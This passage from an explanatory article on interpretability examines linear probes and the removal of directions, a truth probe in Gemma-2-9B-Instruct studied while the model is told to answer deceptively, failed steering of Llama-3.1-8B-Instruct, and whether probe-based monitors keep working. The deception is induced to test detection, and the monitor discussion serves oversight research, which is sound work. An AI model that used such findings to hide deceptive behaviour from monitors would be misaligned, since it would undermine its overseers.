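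Repeatedly removing directions can also give misleading results. In one Parity run, after the removal of 23 directions from the last layer, a new probe was right only 51.4% of the time, but the network still solved the task. A rescaling and a linear rule are normally enough to produce the answer from that layer, so the new probe had probably missed a rule that was still there.

The number of dimensions removed also affects the comparison with random directions. On the bracket task, removing 32 of 128 dimensions from a transformer's first layer eliminated 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. Removing 100 dimensions eliminated 93%, compared with 59% for random directions. Studies that remove different numbers of directions for different properties, as Elazar and colleagues had to, therefore can't use the drops in accuracy to rank the properties by importance.

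A high probe score doesn't show where to intervene either. In a version of Pythia-160M trained further on the bracket task, the probe scored highest at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

### Parts of a truth probe

A probe's direction can also mix information that the network uses with information that only the probe uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separated true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly small changes in each one affected the model's answer. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features.

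| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Despite the paper's title, the probe's direction did affect the model's answers. The probe's weights alone, however, were not enough to identify the features responsible. The 16 features most aligned with the probe shifted its score more than three times as much as the shared features did, but changed about half as many answers.

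The random features are a weak control because most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero on any given text, so removing them changes nothing. Jiang's controls included random directions along which the activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction, which is a fairer test. The contrast between the two chosen sets does not depend on the random features. Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, and removing the shared ones took away only 5.7%, so the size of the change cannot explain why removing the shared features mattered more.

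The shared features that Tiwari and colleagues found pushed the model towards saying "True", whether or not that was correct, so they did not control whether it answered honestly. In a test on 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model.

### A failure that steering did not correct

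If a network uses a decodable variable, steering might correct its behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried this on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Liu targeted a failure called overthinking, where the model gives a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly in at least 60% of attempts.

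A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% ordinary accuracy, which the paper's abstract mislabels as balanced accuracy. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 66.7%. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 62.3%, compared with 50% for chance, so the signal is real but weak.

Liu tried 29 steering configurations on the 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined more closely, but at least as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction was therefore connected to something the model's accuracy depended on, even though adding to it did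 not help.

These results fit more than one explanation. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers, or is part of it. The probe may also detect a consequence of the failure, and changing a consequence need not repair its cause. A probe scored only 54.4% at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so most of the signal arose while the model was answering. The 29 failures don't rule out all corrections, since a small neural network that learned how to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

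A failed attempt at steering is thus poor evidence that a network doesn't use a variable.

### What a monitor needs

People who build monitors can accept all these results, and Liu's study supports their approach. A related probe, which predicted whether an answer was correct, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. The best of five other confidence measures that also needed only one run of the model had an AUROC of 0.569. Answering only the 60% of questions on which the probe was most confident would have raised the model's accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt made its answers worse.

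Whether the network uses a signal may still affect how long a monitor based on that signal keeps working. If the network does not depend on the signal, further training could alter or erase it without affecting the network's performance, and nobody would notice until they tested the monitor again.

Removing a variable may have no effect even if the network uses it, because the network may use several copies and still work when it loses one. Jiang's experiments show that this happens, and that fitting one more probe is enough to detect the surviving copies. Redundancy explains a lack of effect only where a new probe still succeeds. It does not explain the result in BERT's last layer, where linear probes could no longer find the phrase boundaries after the removal, and BERT predicted words as well as before.
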